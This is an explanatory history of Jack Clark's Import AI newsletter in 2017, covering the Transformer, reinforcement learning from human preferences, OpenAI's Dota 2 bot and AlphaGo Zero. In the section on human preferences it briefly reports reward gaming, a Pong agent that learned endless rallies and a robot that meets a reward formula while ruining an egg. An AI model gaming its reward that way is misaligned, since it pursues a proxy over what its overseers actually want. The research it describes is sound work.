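# Import AI in 2017: how Jack Clark's newsletter covered deep learning and AI policy

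## What Import AI was in 2017, who wrote it and who read it

Import AI is a weekly email newsletter about artificial intelligence (AI) research. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, started it in 2016 and still writes it. Through 2017 he wrote it in his spare time while working for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning software that could match people across most kinds of thinking. Each issue covered research papers, company announcements and government plans from that week, with Clark's comments. Titles usually listed three of the week's stories. The title of *#62*, for example, listed Amazon's 100,000 warehouse robots, a public collection of chest X-rays and a Google paper on robot grasping.

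### Clark's route to OpenAI

Clark covered distributed systems, software that runs across many computers at once, for The Register, a British technology news site. He then covered AI for Bloomberg and BusinessWeek, according to *Jack Clark*, a short O'Reilly biography from his OpenAI years. He has since described himself as "the world's only neural network reporter" during his time at Bloomberg.

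Clark left journalism in 2016. He told his subscribers that he would start within weeks as OpenAI's Strategy and Communications Director, a job that "basically entails explaining AI to the world", including to journalists, researchers and regulators. He said he would continue the newsletter in his spare time.

Clark formally worked in communications throughout 2017, but his work turned to policy before his title did. In January, ACM SIGAI's *Kim-Mai Cutler Interview with Jack Clark* (2017), a notice on the blog of a computer scientists' society, pointed readers to an interview with him on AI and public policy. In September, beneath a notice of an AI policy job in Issue 58, Clark remarked from experience that the work involves a lot of reporting: finding out who knows what, then talking to them. When he testified to a committee of the US Congress in April 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*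 (Clark, 2018) still gave his communications title. The biography that the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) published for the same hearing says he "focuses on AI policy and strategy" and mentions a 2017 talk on dual use (research that can serve both harmless and harmful ends) and his part in the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks AI progress. By February 2019 he was OpenAI's Policy Director, according to 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping*, a podcast recorded on the day OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2.

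### What an issue looked like

At the start of 2017, an issue consisted of short paragraphs, each starting with a headline on the same line as the text. In Issue 29, Clark wrote five sentences about Ford's plan to spend $1 billion on AI and two lines of figures about the size of Google's codebase. From about Issue 47, in June, most headlines had their own line. Clark's comments followed on separate lines, each starting with an ellipsis, and the last usually linked to the paper or article.

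Some labels appeared week after week. "Components used" introduced the software, hardware or data behind a result, and "Number of the week" marked a striking figure. Clark also gave mock awards. In #62, the prize for turn of phrase went to a paper that described a set of Air Force images as having "been truthed". "OpenAI Bits and Pieces", near the end, covered papers and code from his employer. "Tech Tales", a science fiction story by Clark, usually closed the issue, often with a list of the technologies that had inspired it.

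Issue 58, from early September, is typical. Clark asked readers to help review applications to a small grants programme, reported that Amazon's and Microsoft's voice assistants would be able to summon each other, noted new simulated robots in a free physics program and linked to an artist's system for sketching faces. He also shared a checklist for debugging neural networks. He wrote at more length about two papers, one on identifying people who cover their faces and one on generating fake restaurant reviews. The issue then covered an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks about robots at the Fukushima nuclear plant, Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and the policy job. The number of the week was 5.1 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), the computing power that the translation company DeepL claimed to have. OpenAI's section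 had one entry, about tidied-up code. In the story, a detective in Portland in 2023 finds that someone has hijacked the city's drones.

Most of each issue reported other people's work, and Clark often marked where his own view began. When researchers reported up to 96.9% accuracy for a lipreading system, he advised readers in Issue 59 to subtract roughly another ten points because the test videos had such plain backgrounds, and said this was a guess. He worked alone, and mentions writing Issue 29 on a Sunday. He also made mistakes. He was writing fast around Issue 52, and Issue 50 went out with "TK", a reporter's placeholder for a fact still to come, twice in one sentence about Baidu's self-driving software. In Issue 56 he converted 200 gigabytes into 0.002 exabytes, ten thousand times too much. It is best to check the newsletter's figures against the papers he linked.

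### Terms that Clark took for granted

Clark seldom explained the basics. In Issue 57, he described deep reinforcement learning in one sentence and referred anyone puzzled by it to a survey paper.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which training adjusts. It turns its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. A simple layer multiplies the incoming numbers x by the weights W, adds an offset b, and replaces any negative result with zero, which can be written as h = max(0, Wx + b). Deep learning uses networks with many layers. During training, the software compares the network's output with the right answer and calculates an error L. It then moves each weight w a small step in the direction that reduces the error, so that w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step.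 It repeats this over many examples. In Issue 52 Clark quoted François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, on the limits of deep learning. Chollet thought its one real success was learning to map one kind of data onto another, and that it needed large amounts of human-labelled data to do so.

Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it the right answers. The system, called an agent, tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. In Issue 52, Clark covered an experiment by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which a simple reward led to varied behaviour. Several agents gathered apples in a simulated world where apples grew back fastest near other apples. Each agent could also fire a beam that froze a rival for 25 turns, though firing it earned no reward in itself. At first the agents wandered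 about and picked the apples they found. As they got better at gathering, they depleted the apples, and later some learned to leave enough for the supply to recover.

Trial and error on this scale takes a lot of calculation. Researchers use the word "compute" for the calculation needed to train or run a system, and for the hardware that does it. Much of that hardware is GPUs, graphics processing units, which were first designed for drawing images on screens. A GPU does many small multiplications at once, and these make up most of the calculation in a neural network layer. In Issue 46 Clark gave a rough measure of the change since 2012, when training an image classifier took a week or two on one GPU. Facebook had now done it in an hour on 256. The two runs used similar amounts of chip time (168 to 336 chip-hours in 2012 and 256 in 2017), so much of the gain in speed came from using hundreds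 of chips on one job. TPUs, tensor processing units, are Google's own chips, with common AI operations built into the circuitry. In Issue 57 Clark described them as a bet in which Google had given up flexibility for speed, while Microsoft was buying chips it could reconfigure if neural networks changed.

A benchmark is a fixed, scored test that lets researchers compare systems over time. The best known in 2017 was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with an annual contest. Clark reported in Issue 52 that the winning error rate had fallen to 2.25% from around 15% in 2012, and that this contest would be the last.

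### Readers and sponsors

No subscriber count from 2017 has come to light. The earliest dated figure for the readership, "more than ten thousand experts around the world", is in the biography from the April 2018 hearing. It is a reasonable guide only to the order of magnitude in late 2017. Witnesses normally supply their own biographies, nobody appears to have audited the number, and there is no way to tell how many of the readers were experts.

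The firmest evidence from 2017 is a recommendation by Miles Brundage, then an AI policy researcher at Oxford. He wrote a long careers guide for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on choosing work that does good. In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, he called subscribing to Import AI "the low hanging fruit" for anyone trying to keep up with AI, and advised readers with little background to take an online course as well so that they could follow the terms. 80,000 Hours has since revised the guide, but two sources from June 2017 date the recommendation. Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, wrote on 6 June that the guide had recently come out, and later that month Clark thanked Brundage in Issue 47 for the "nod". Brundage had ties to Clark, whom he thanked in the guide for comments on earlier versions, and by 2019 the two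 were colleagues at OpenAI. Still, the recommendation shows that someone well placed in the small field of AI policy read the newsletter and thought newcomers should too.

The advertisements are also evidence of who read the newsletter. Amplify Partners, a venture capital firm that backs technical founders, was the monthly sponsor in at least five issues between 45 and 55. The AI Conference in San Francisco sponsored Issues 52 and 56 and offered readers a discount code. Advertisers can use such codes to count the buyers an issue brings in, but no count is public. Facebook advertised in Issue 55 for a writer to chronicle its AI research. These organisations evidently expected to reach engineers, founders and people who write about AI. Clark also recruited through the newsletter, asking in Issue 53 for a doctoral student to help with a survey of AI safety. He ran other job notices that were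 not labelled as sponsored, including one from the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard in Issue 47.

No known source from 2017 names a legislator, official or staffer who read Import AI, so claims that it shaped policy that year are unsupported. Clark did have contacts in government. The 2018 biography mentions events with the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, and with the Army Cyber Institute. In the 2019 podcast he said that political staffers in every country he had visited wanted more to read about AI. This suggests demand, but he was speaking two years later and called himself biased in favour of newsletters.

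### An OpenAI employee on OpenAI and its rivals

Clark worked at OpenAI, which gave him a stake in much of what he covered. He reported on its research and on the laboratories it competed with for staff and attention, and his job there was to explain AI to much the same public. Issues 44 to 62 do not open with a disclosure of his employer, but he made the connection plain by keeping most OpenAI news in its own section and writing "we" when the laboratory came up elsewhere. When the chip company Graphcore raised $30 million, he named four investors from OpenAI, one of whom also worked at UC Berkeley, and gave their affiliations.

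Elsewhere, readers needed to know the background already. In Issue 55, Clark observed that DeepMind's first agents for the video game StarCraft II relied on an older training method, and he looked forward to seeing newer ones tried. The first he named was proximal policy optimization, but he did not mention that it came from OpenAI, which had released it a few weeks earlier. (The second, feudal networks, came from DeepMind.) His remarks on competitors could be sharp. He wrote in Issue 51 that Microsoft's research had lacked "a huge sense of momentum", and he complained in Issue 52 that a DeepMind survey of neuroscience and AI mostly cited DeepMind. Both comments may well be fair, but Clark was director of communications at OpenAI, a rival of both companies.

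The same issues contain evidence that Clark was not simply promoting OpenAI. He praised DeepMind's work when he thought it was good, and in Issue 60 he described a new OpenAI paper on agents that model one another as "incredibly early" and tested only in toy settings. Bias in his choice of stories is harder to judge than bias in his tone, because the archive doesn't show which stories he decided to leave out.

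Sponsorship raised a smaller problem of the same kind. The issue that carried Facebook's advert also had an item on two academics joining the company. In that item, Clark wrote that Facebook had "led the charge" in making its site accessible. He labelled the advert as sponsored, and nothing suggests that the payment influenced his praise.

### The newsletter in 2026

In 2016 Clark described his job as explaining AI to the world, which is the nearest thing to a statement of purpose from the early period. His aim has since become grander. In *About*, he says the greatest challenge of the century is making a fast-moving technical world "legible" to large numbers of people, and argues that closing such gaps in information will help keep societies stable. He now publishes through Substack, a newsletter platform, and sells subscriptions that include early access to some essays.

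Clark has also left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, so he still has a stake in the industry he writes about. The readership has grown many times over, though the counts still come from biographies. OECD's *Jack Clark* put it at more than 25,000 in 2022, and his own website gave 70,000 a week in February 2026. By August, *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, on the website of the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, gave more than 100,000 a week and listed him as Anthropic's Head of Public Benefit.

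## June 2017: the Transformer paper and learning from human feedback

In *Import AI Issue 47*, Clark (2017) covered two papers whose methods companies later combined to make chatbots. One, from Google, introduced the Transformer, a neural network design for text and other sequences. The other, from OpenAI and DeepMind, described how to train software using people's choices between pairs of video clips. Clark gave each paper a short item and did not connect them.

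### Why recurrent networks were slow to train

In 2017 most translation systems used recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time. After each word, it computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from that word and the previous hidden state. The most common kind was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which has extra weights that control how much of the old state to keep.

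This chain slows training because the computer cannot calculate the state for the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, however many processors are free. It can work on several sentences at once, but long sentences soon fill the memory. The chain also makes connections between distant words harder to learn, because two words can affect each other only through every step between them. In *Tensor2Tensor Transformers*, a talk at Stanford in July, Kaiser (2017), one of the Google authors, listed slow training and trouble with long sequences among the drawbacks of LSTMs.

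Researchers already had a partial remedy called attention, which lets a network draw directly on any word in a sentence, but they had nearly always added it to a recurrent network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented a network that used attention without recurrence.

### How attention works

Each word enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers. The network multiplies it by three sets of learned weights to produce three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a word, the network compares that word's query with the key of every word in the sentence. The better the match, the more of that word's value goes into the result. For all the words together, the calculation is:

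Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per word, and d is the length of a key. QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of words by multiplying one word's query and the other's key number by number and adding up the products. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

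Take the sentence "she drank tea", with invented numbers and keys of length 4. Suppose the query for "drank" is (2, 0, 2, 0).

| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 0) |
| drank | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 1) |
| tea | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 1) |

The new vector for "drank" is 0.24 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.67 × (1, 1), or (0.91, 0.76). About two thirds of it comes from "tea".

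Without the division by √4, "tea" would have a weight of 0.87. Longer keys produce more widely spread scores, so softmax gives almost all the weight to one word. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training would then stall, because small changes to the network's weights would hardly alter the output. Their keys had 64 numbers, so they divided by √64, or 8.

Attention processes all the words in a sentence at once, which a GPU can do in a few large multiplications. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sentence's length, but attention still needs less calculation than a recurrent layer as long as the sentence has fewer words than each word's vector has numbers. The standard model's vectors had 512 numbers, far more than the words in an ordinary sentence.

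A single round of attention averages everything together, which can blur different relations between words. The Transformer therefore runs eight rounds, called "heads", in parallel in each attention layer. Each head has its own learned weights and can pick out a different relation. The network then joins the eight results and mixes them with one more set of weights. Because each head uses short vectors, the eight together take about as much computation as one full-sized round.

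Attention by itself ignores word order, so the designers added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word's vector to mark its position. The finished model still writes a translation one word at a time. It is faster in training because the correct translation is already available, so the software can process all its words at once, with later words masked.

### The translation results

Vaswani and colleagues scored their translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Their larger model scored 28.4 from English to German, two points above the best earlier result. That result came from an ensemble, a group of models working together. From English to French it scored 41.8, against 41.3 for the best ensemble. (One passage in the paper still gives 41.0 for French.)

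Training the larger model took three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. A smaller version took 12 hours. The smaller version scored 27.3 on German, higher than every earlier system in the comparison, but its French score of 38.1 was lower than that of every earlier system that had one.

The amount of computation the design saved depended on which earlier system it was compared with. For German, the larger model used about as much computation as a single copy of Google's previous recurrent system, which had scored 24.6. For French, the best earlier ensemble had used roughly fifty times as much as the larger model.

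### "One Model To Learn Them All"

Clark told readers to "pay attention to Google's new attention paper". He reported that the technique had set a record in English-to-German translation and was "claimed to be significantly simpler than its forebears". He explained that the researchers had used fewer components by replacing the usual layers with "ones that use intention instead" (he meant "attention"). He also quoted their plan to try the design on images, audio and video. He gave no scores and didn't mention training time, which was half of the case for the Transformer.

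He expected such research to produce "generic neural network building blocks" for larger composite models. His example was *One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, 2017), which he had covered in the item just above and treated as the bigger trend. The paper described one network trained on eight tasks at once: recognising images, captioning them, transcribing speech, parsing English sentences and translating in four directions. Small sub-networks converted text, images and sound into a common form. A shared body then processed everything using attention, convolutions (layers that detect local patterns) and a pool of 240 "expert" sub-networks, four of which it used at a time.

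All seven authors had also worked on the Transformer. Their combined network fell well short of the best results of the day. It scored 21.2 in English-to-German translation, against 26.0 for the leading specialised system they cited, and 30.5 against 40.5 in English-to-French. On ImageNet, the right label was among its first five guesses 86% of the time, against 95% for the best system. The authors had done little tuning and expected the gap to shrink.

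More promisingly, tasks with little data gained from sharing a network. Trained on parsing alone, the network parsed 11.7% of sentences completely correctly. Adding ImageNet, an image dataset with no obvious connection to grammar, raised this to 12.7%, and training on all eight tasks raised it to 14.5%.

Clark reported none of these figures. He announced "the era of giant frankenAIs" and connected the paper to an MIT network from the week before that combined images, sound and text. He predicted that people would gather huge datasets and train single models with broad abilities, and that new components would follow. The first prediction has held up well. On the second, he had the relationship between the two papers backwards. He saw the Transformer as a component of a composite model, but it became the basis of the large general models that followed.

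### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The robot might satisfy a simple reward formula and still ruin the egg. People can recognise a good attempt, but an agent may need thousands of hours of practice, far too many for anyone to score. Christiano and colleagues posted their solution on 12 June, the same day the Transformer paper appeared.

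Their method runs three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts in a game or simulation and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a second neural network, the reward model, supplying the reward.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. They can also call it a tie or decline to compare them.
3. The software adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.

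The third step uses a rule that connects rewards to choices. If the reward model gives the first clip a total of R₁ and the second R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). Totals of 3 and 2, for example, give the first clip a 73% chance. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the choices people made. The researchers trained three reward models, averaged their outputs, and mostly asked people about clips on which the three disagreed.

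For simulated robots, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to agents trained on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500. Each comparison took a contractor three to five seconds, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. The researchers also had no reward formula for backflips, but they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do them with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

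The Atari results were uneven. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than the one trained on the ordinary reward, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Each result with real people comes from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

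When the researchers collected all the human feedback for the game Pong at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

### Two sentences, then three later items

In the title of issue 47, Clark wrote that OpenAI and DeepMind "use humans to train safe AI". He covered the work at the very end of the issue, in the OpenAI news section after the short story. In two sentences, he said that the laboratories had trained agents to behave in ways "they think humans will approve of", and that the work had implications for AI safety and made promising use of data. He didn't mention the clips, the reward model or the amount of feedback.

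Clark knew more about the paper than he told readers, since Christiano and colleagues thank him for reading drafts. His entry was probably short because entries in the OpenAI section usually were, rather than because he doubted the paper. The title also went further than the evidence. Christiano and colleagues had tested their method only on games and simulated robots, and they called the work a step towards using reinforcement learning on complex real-world tasks. On safety, they said only that if people could communicate their actual objectives to AI systems, that would be a significant step towards addressing worries about misaligned goals.

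Clark returned to the subject in three later issues. In Issue 52, he covered a related method from Oxford and Stanford in which a person blocks an agent's worst moves and software learns to do the blocking. The overseers spent four and a half hours on it, and Clark suggested that researchers routinely measure this human time. In Issue 54, he announced that Tom Brown, who co-wrote the June paper, had released a free version of the preference software, and he asked readers to send him their experiments.

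Clark gave his first full explanation of the idea in Issue 62, about fifteen weeks after the first item. He opened with a Google project that used people's judgements to improve computer-generated images. He wrote that human feedback lets a system pursue a goal that nobody has spelled out, "even though neither party may know exactly what they're optimizing". He added that reducing the amount of feedback needed would make harder problems feasible.

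### Did Clark miss the story?

For the rest of the summer, the newsletter's main language stories were about recurrent networks. In Issue 54, Clark reported that Facebook had moved its whole translation service, which handled 4.5 billion translations a day, to LSTMs and had raised its BLEU scores by 11%. He also reported in that issue that Salesforce had improved other language software by 2.5% to 16% by reusing what an LSTM had learned from translation.

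Issue 55 covered another LSTM from Salesforce, which set a record for predicting the next word in a text. Clark described it as a combination of many recent inventions and saw a trend away from large general systems towards "assembling and combining together various components". This trend is hard to reconcile with his June prediction about single models, though it fits his interest in building blocks.

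His reading of the field was common. In the August post *Transformer*, Uszkoreit (2017), another of the paper's authors, still placed recurrent networks "at the core of the leading approaches". Sebastian Ruder started NLP News, a newsletter on language research, in July. Its second issue, *NMT, beam search, & food*, covered machine translation in depth but left out the Transformer. Ruder cited another paper showing that a carefully tuned LSTM could beat more complicated designs, and concluded that "LSTMs are here to stay". Clark, who covered all of AI, had at least told his readers about the Transformer paper.

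Computer Vision News treated the Transformer as more significant that summer. Its *Understanding Google's Transformer* made the design the research review of the month and presented "One Model" as one of several papers built on it. Two years later the physicist Paul Ginsparg still called the Transformer a "fad", but he also noted in *Attention is all you get* (2019) that it had replaced recurrent networks in most work on sequences.

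### How the two methods came together

OpenAI combined the methods in its Transformer language models, most visibly in ChatGPT in 2022. People ranked written answers instead of video clips, a reward model learned from the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the language model on that reward. The Transformer is still the standard design, and *Attention and Transformers* (Yang, 2026), a lecture for Stanford's course on language processing, presents it as the successor to recurrence. Training also still uses preferences, though the better and worse answers may now come from other AI models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, draws on this approach.

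## August to December 2017: the Dota 2 bot, AlphaGo Zero and the growth of compute

Between August and December 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind announced three game-playing systems that learned by self-play, or playing against copies of themselves. OpenAI's bot beat professionals at a cut-down version of the video game Dota 2. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go, and AlphaZero used nearly the same method for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Self-play required a lot of hardware. Clark reported in *Issue 72* that AlphaZero had used 5,000 TPUs just to generate its games. By then he had been arguing for months that computers mattered more to AI development than data did.

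### One against one at The International

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Waves of weak, computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along three lanes guarded by towers, and a player earns gold for landing the last hit on an enemy creep. Players see only part of the map.

OpenAI's bot played only a small part of this game. On 11 August it faced Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, on the main stage of The International, the game's annual championship. According to Kotaku's *An AI Is Beating Some Of The Best Dota Players*, they fought only in the middle lane, and the first to get two kills or destroy the opponent's first tower won the match. The rules barred two items that help players manage health and mana, the energy that heroes spend on spells. Dendi chose the hero Shadow Fiend, and the bot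 used the same one.

The bot won both games. In the first, it slowed its own creeps at the start, which drew Dendi further into its territory. Within three minutes, it had twice as many last hits as he did. In the second game, Dendi tried to copy the bot's aggressive style and died within about two minutes.

OpenAI said in its announcement, *Dota 2* (2017), that it had followed standard tournament rules and that the bot acted about as often per minute as an average human. PC Gamer countered in *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* that the conditions favoured the bot, because Shadow Fiend depends on exact timing and placement and the bot received data such as distances directly from the game. In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* (2017), a blogger also wondered about reaction speed, but pointed out that fast play helps less with one hero than with a whole army,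 as in StarCraft.

### How the bot learned

The announcement said the bot had learned "from scratch by self-play", without imitating people or searching ahead through possible moves. Five days later, OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) showed that people had helped the bot more than that phrase suggests.

The bot received a list of facts about the heroes, creeps and nearby terrain, which OpenAI meant to match what a human could see. It chose actions such as moving, attacking or using an item, and earned rewards for winning and for simpler things such as health and last hits. It played against copies of itself, which improved as it did. OpenAI argued that a system that learns from examples can only be as good as the examples, whereas in self-play the data improves along with the player.

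OpenAI did not describe the bot's internals that August, but in 2018 it described its five-player system as a larger version of the solo one. The larger system ran on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores and used proximal policy optimization, a method that limits how far each round of training can change an agent's behaviour.

People helped the bot at several points. They listed a few dozen sets of items the bot could buy, and they trained its opening move, the creep block, separately. When a professional called Pajkatt beat it with an unusual early purchase, they added that purchase to the list. Two days later a new version began losing health in the first wave of creeps, so they used an older version for that wave and finished the repair twenty minutes before the next opponent arrived.

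The bot's results improved quickly. For scale, 58% of players have a rating below 3,000 and 99.99% are below 7,500.

| Date | Opponent | Opponent's rating | Bot's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | Tester | 1,500 | Won |
| 30 June | Tester | 3,000 | Won most games |
| 8 July | Semi-professional tester | 7,500 | Barely got its first win |
| 7 August | Pajkatt | 8,500 | Won 2–1 |
| 9 August | Arteezy | 10,000 | Won 10–0 |
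| 10 August | Sumail | 8,300 | Won 6–0 |
| 11 August | Dendi | 7,300 | Won 2–0 |

In Issue 55, Clark covered his employer's victory in one sentence and a link. He wrote that the bot had trained "predominantly via self-play", which was more accurate than "from scratch". A week later, in Issue 56, he concluded from the victory that a small amount of human effort and a large amount of compute could take a system from below human level to above it "within certain narrow domains", and he called this "a taste of things to come". In Issue 65, in October, he overstated the speed when he wrote that self-play had done this "in a few days". OpenAI's timeline shows two months between the bot beating the 1,500-rated tester and beating the top professionals.

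### How players beat it

Sumail called the bot unbeatable, but OpenAI also let the public play it at The International. Dot Esports reported that non-professionals had won all 50 prizes for beating it by the end of the day. Over more than 1,000 games, three kinds of trick worked:

- Players lured the enemy creeps into chasing them around the map, again and again, until the bot's undefended tower fell.
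- They bought two cheap items that made them faster than the bot, got an early kill and then needed only one more.
- Very skilled players landed three to five spells in quick succession and killed the bot at the start of the game.

OpenAI thought it could fix these weaknesses one at a time, as it had after Pajkatt's win, but recognised that this would not be enough in the full game, where a system must cope with strange, new situations. Clark linked to the post that described the tricks but did not mention them himself. His phrase "narrow domains" covers the limits of the solo game, but readers would not have learned from it that amateurs could beat the bot even in that game.

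Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) reported in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a team of five OpenAI bots beat the world champions in April 2019 after ten months of training. The bots then won 99.4% of 7,215 games against the public, according to *Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords*.

### Results that were hard to repeat

Without details of the bot's design, nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the 2017 experiment. Even published work in reinforcement learning was hard to reproduce. In Issue 61, Clark praised *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, a "brave" paper on the problem by researchers at McGill University and Maluuba, a Canadian company owned by Microsoft. They found that small changes to standard algorithms could drastically change performance.

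Chance alone could have the same effect. In one test, the researchers trained the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the chance events of training. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages were so far apart that a reader could have taken them for results from two different algorithms.

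Clark concluded that researchers needed better code and an agreed set of benchmarks. In Issue 64 he quoted DeepMind's Volodymyr Mnih: "In deep RL, literally nothing is solved yet." When several universities invited people to reproduce papers submitted to a 2018 conference, Clark predicted in Issue 65 that the results would be "broadly damning".

This criticism has held up well. In 2021 researchers at Google and Mila, a Montreal institute, found that many newer comparisons of algorithms were also unreliable because they used too few training runs. The problem is most serious when one method beats another by a few per cent. It casts little doubt on the bot's 10–0 win over Arteezy, but that win doesn't show how often the same training would have produced so strong a bot.

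### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

In May 2017 DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, 3–0. In Issue 44, Clark was most interested in how little hardware AlphaGo needed. It ran on a single board of TPUs and used a tenth as much computation as its previous version. He attributed this to careful engineering and to "dawning intelligence from greater algorithms". The reduction was in the computation used to play the game, and it doesn't show how much computation training required.

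The original AlphaGo learned from tens of thousands of human games. It used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, along with a search through possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in October, used no human games and only one network. It learned in a cycle:

1. The network looks at a board position and produces two outputs. One is a list of probabilities, p, for every legal move. The other is a value, v, between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win.
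2. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations 1,600 times. At each step it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found so far after that move. U is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has rarely tried: U = c·P·√N / (1 + n), where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to all moves from that position, n is the number of visits to this one, and c sets how much to explore.
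3. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update the averages along the path. Good moves attract more visits. The share of visits that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess.
4. The program picks a move using π and continues until the game ends. It records the result, z, as 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
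5. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The next games use the improved network.

The quantity that training reduces is:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in predicting the winner. The second is a sum over all moves and is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The last term penalizes large weights. Here θ is the set of all the network's weights and λ is a small constant.

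Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives two moves a probability of 0.5 each and the position a value of 0.2. The search spends 1,200 of its 1,600 visits on the first move, so π is 0.75 for that move and 0.25 for the other, and the player wins. The value error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and the move term is 0.69. The move term would have been 0.56 if the network's probabilities had matched the search's. Training therefore raises both the first move's probability and the position's value.

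The network learns to copy the search, which is always somewhat stronger than the network alone. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network a better target. The only reward is the result of the game, although the designers also supplied the rules of Go and used the board's symmetry.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, using four TPUs to the older program's 48. DeepMind also trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games, and it beat AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten the best human players, by 89 games to 11.

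### An "intelligence explosion"?

Clark named AlphaGo Zero in the title of Issue 65 and covered it in a short item headed "Intelligence explosions". He reported that it had learned entirely from self-play and could beat all its predecessors. He was most intrigued by "how rapidly it goes from nothing to something", and he compared it with the Dota 2 bot. He left out its search method, match scores and training times.

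The heading was too strong, because an intelligence explosion normally means that an AI system improves its own design and gets better at doing so, which speeds up its progress. AlphaGo Zero improved its play under a training method that people had fixed in advance, and its progress slowed as training went on. Others used the term too. In the same issue, Clark linked to an op-ed by his colleagues Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, which he said was partly about "intelligence explosions from self-play".

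Other people doubted that success at Go meant much outside the game. In Issue 45, Clark had linked to a post by Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, about what AlphaGo could and could not do. Karpathy pointed out that Go is unusually convenient for a computer because nothing is hidden or left to chance, the possible moves form a fixed list, a program can simulate the game perfectly, and the winner is always clear. A robot picking up objects has none of these advantages. In Issue 47, Clark suggested that AlphaGo might fail if someone changed the shape of the board.

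AlphaZero answered part of this objection in December. Clark saw it as proof of the method's generality and perhaps DeepMind's "crowning achievement" in Go. His statement that it had defeated "a world champion in each case" could mislead, because the champions were other programs. DeepMind reported 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against the chess program Stockfish in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so AlphaZero's network was evidently much better at choosing which ones to examine. Chess players complained that Stockfish had run with too little memory and an awkward time limit. In 2018 DeepMind held a 1,000-game match under fairer conditions, and AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

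*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, reports that AlphaZero also slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go without using the board's symmetry. It had to train separately for each game, though, and all three games are tidy in the way Karpathy described. The method was much easier to extend from Go to similar problems than to the physical world.

The doubt about unfamiliar positions has also proved justified. In 2023 researchers beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human and trained in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero, in more than 97% of games. They did it by building an encircling pattern of stones that KataGo misjudged. Like the Dota 2 bot, KataGo could still lose to odd tactics that had rarely come up in its training.

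### What compute cost

The newsletter's figures on compute were scattered through short items on other subjects, and many were second-hand. In Issue 43, Clark quoted a Hacker News user who had spent $5,000 in a week on four training runs of an ImageNet classifier for one conference paper. The user feared that universities would no longer be able to do research that mattered to companies like Google. Google was offering researchers free use of 1,000 TPUs, but Clark doubted that such offers could last.

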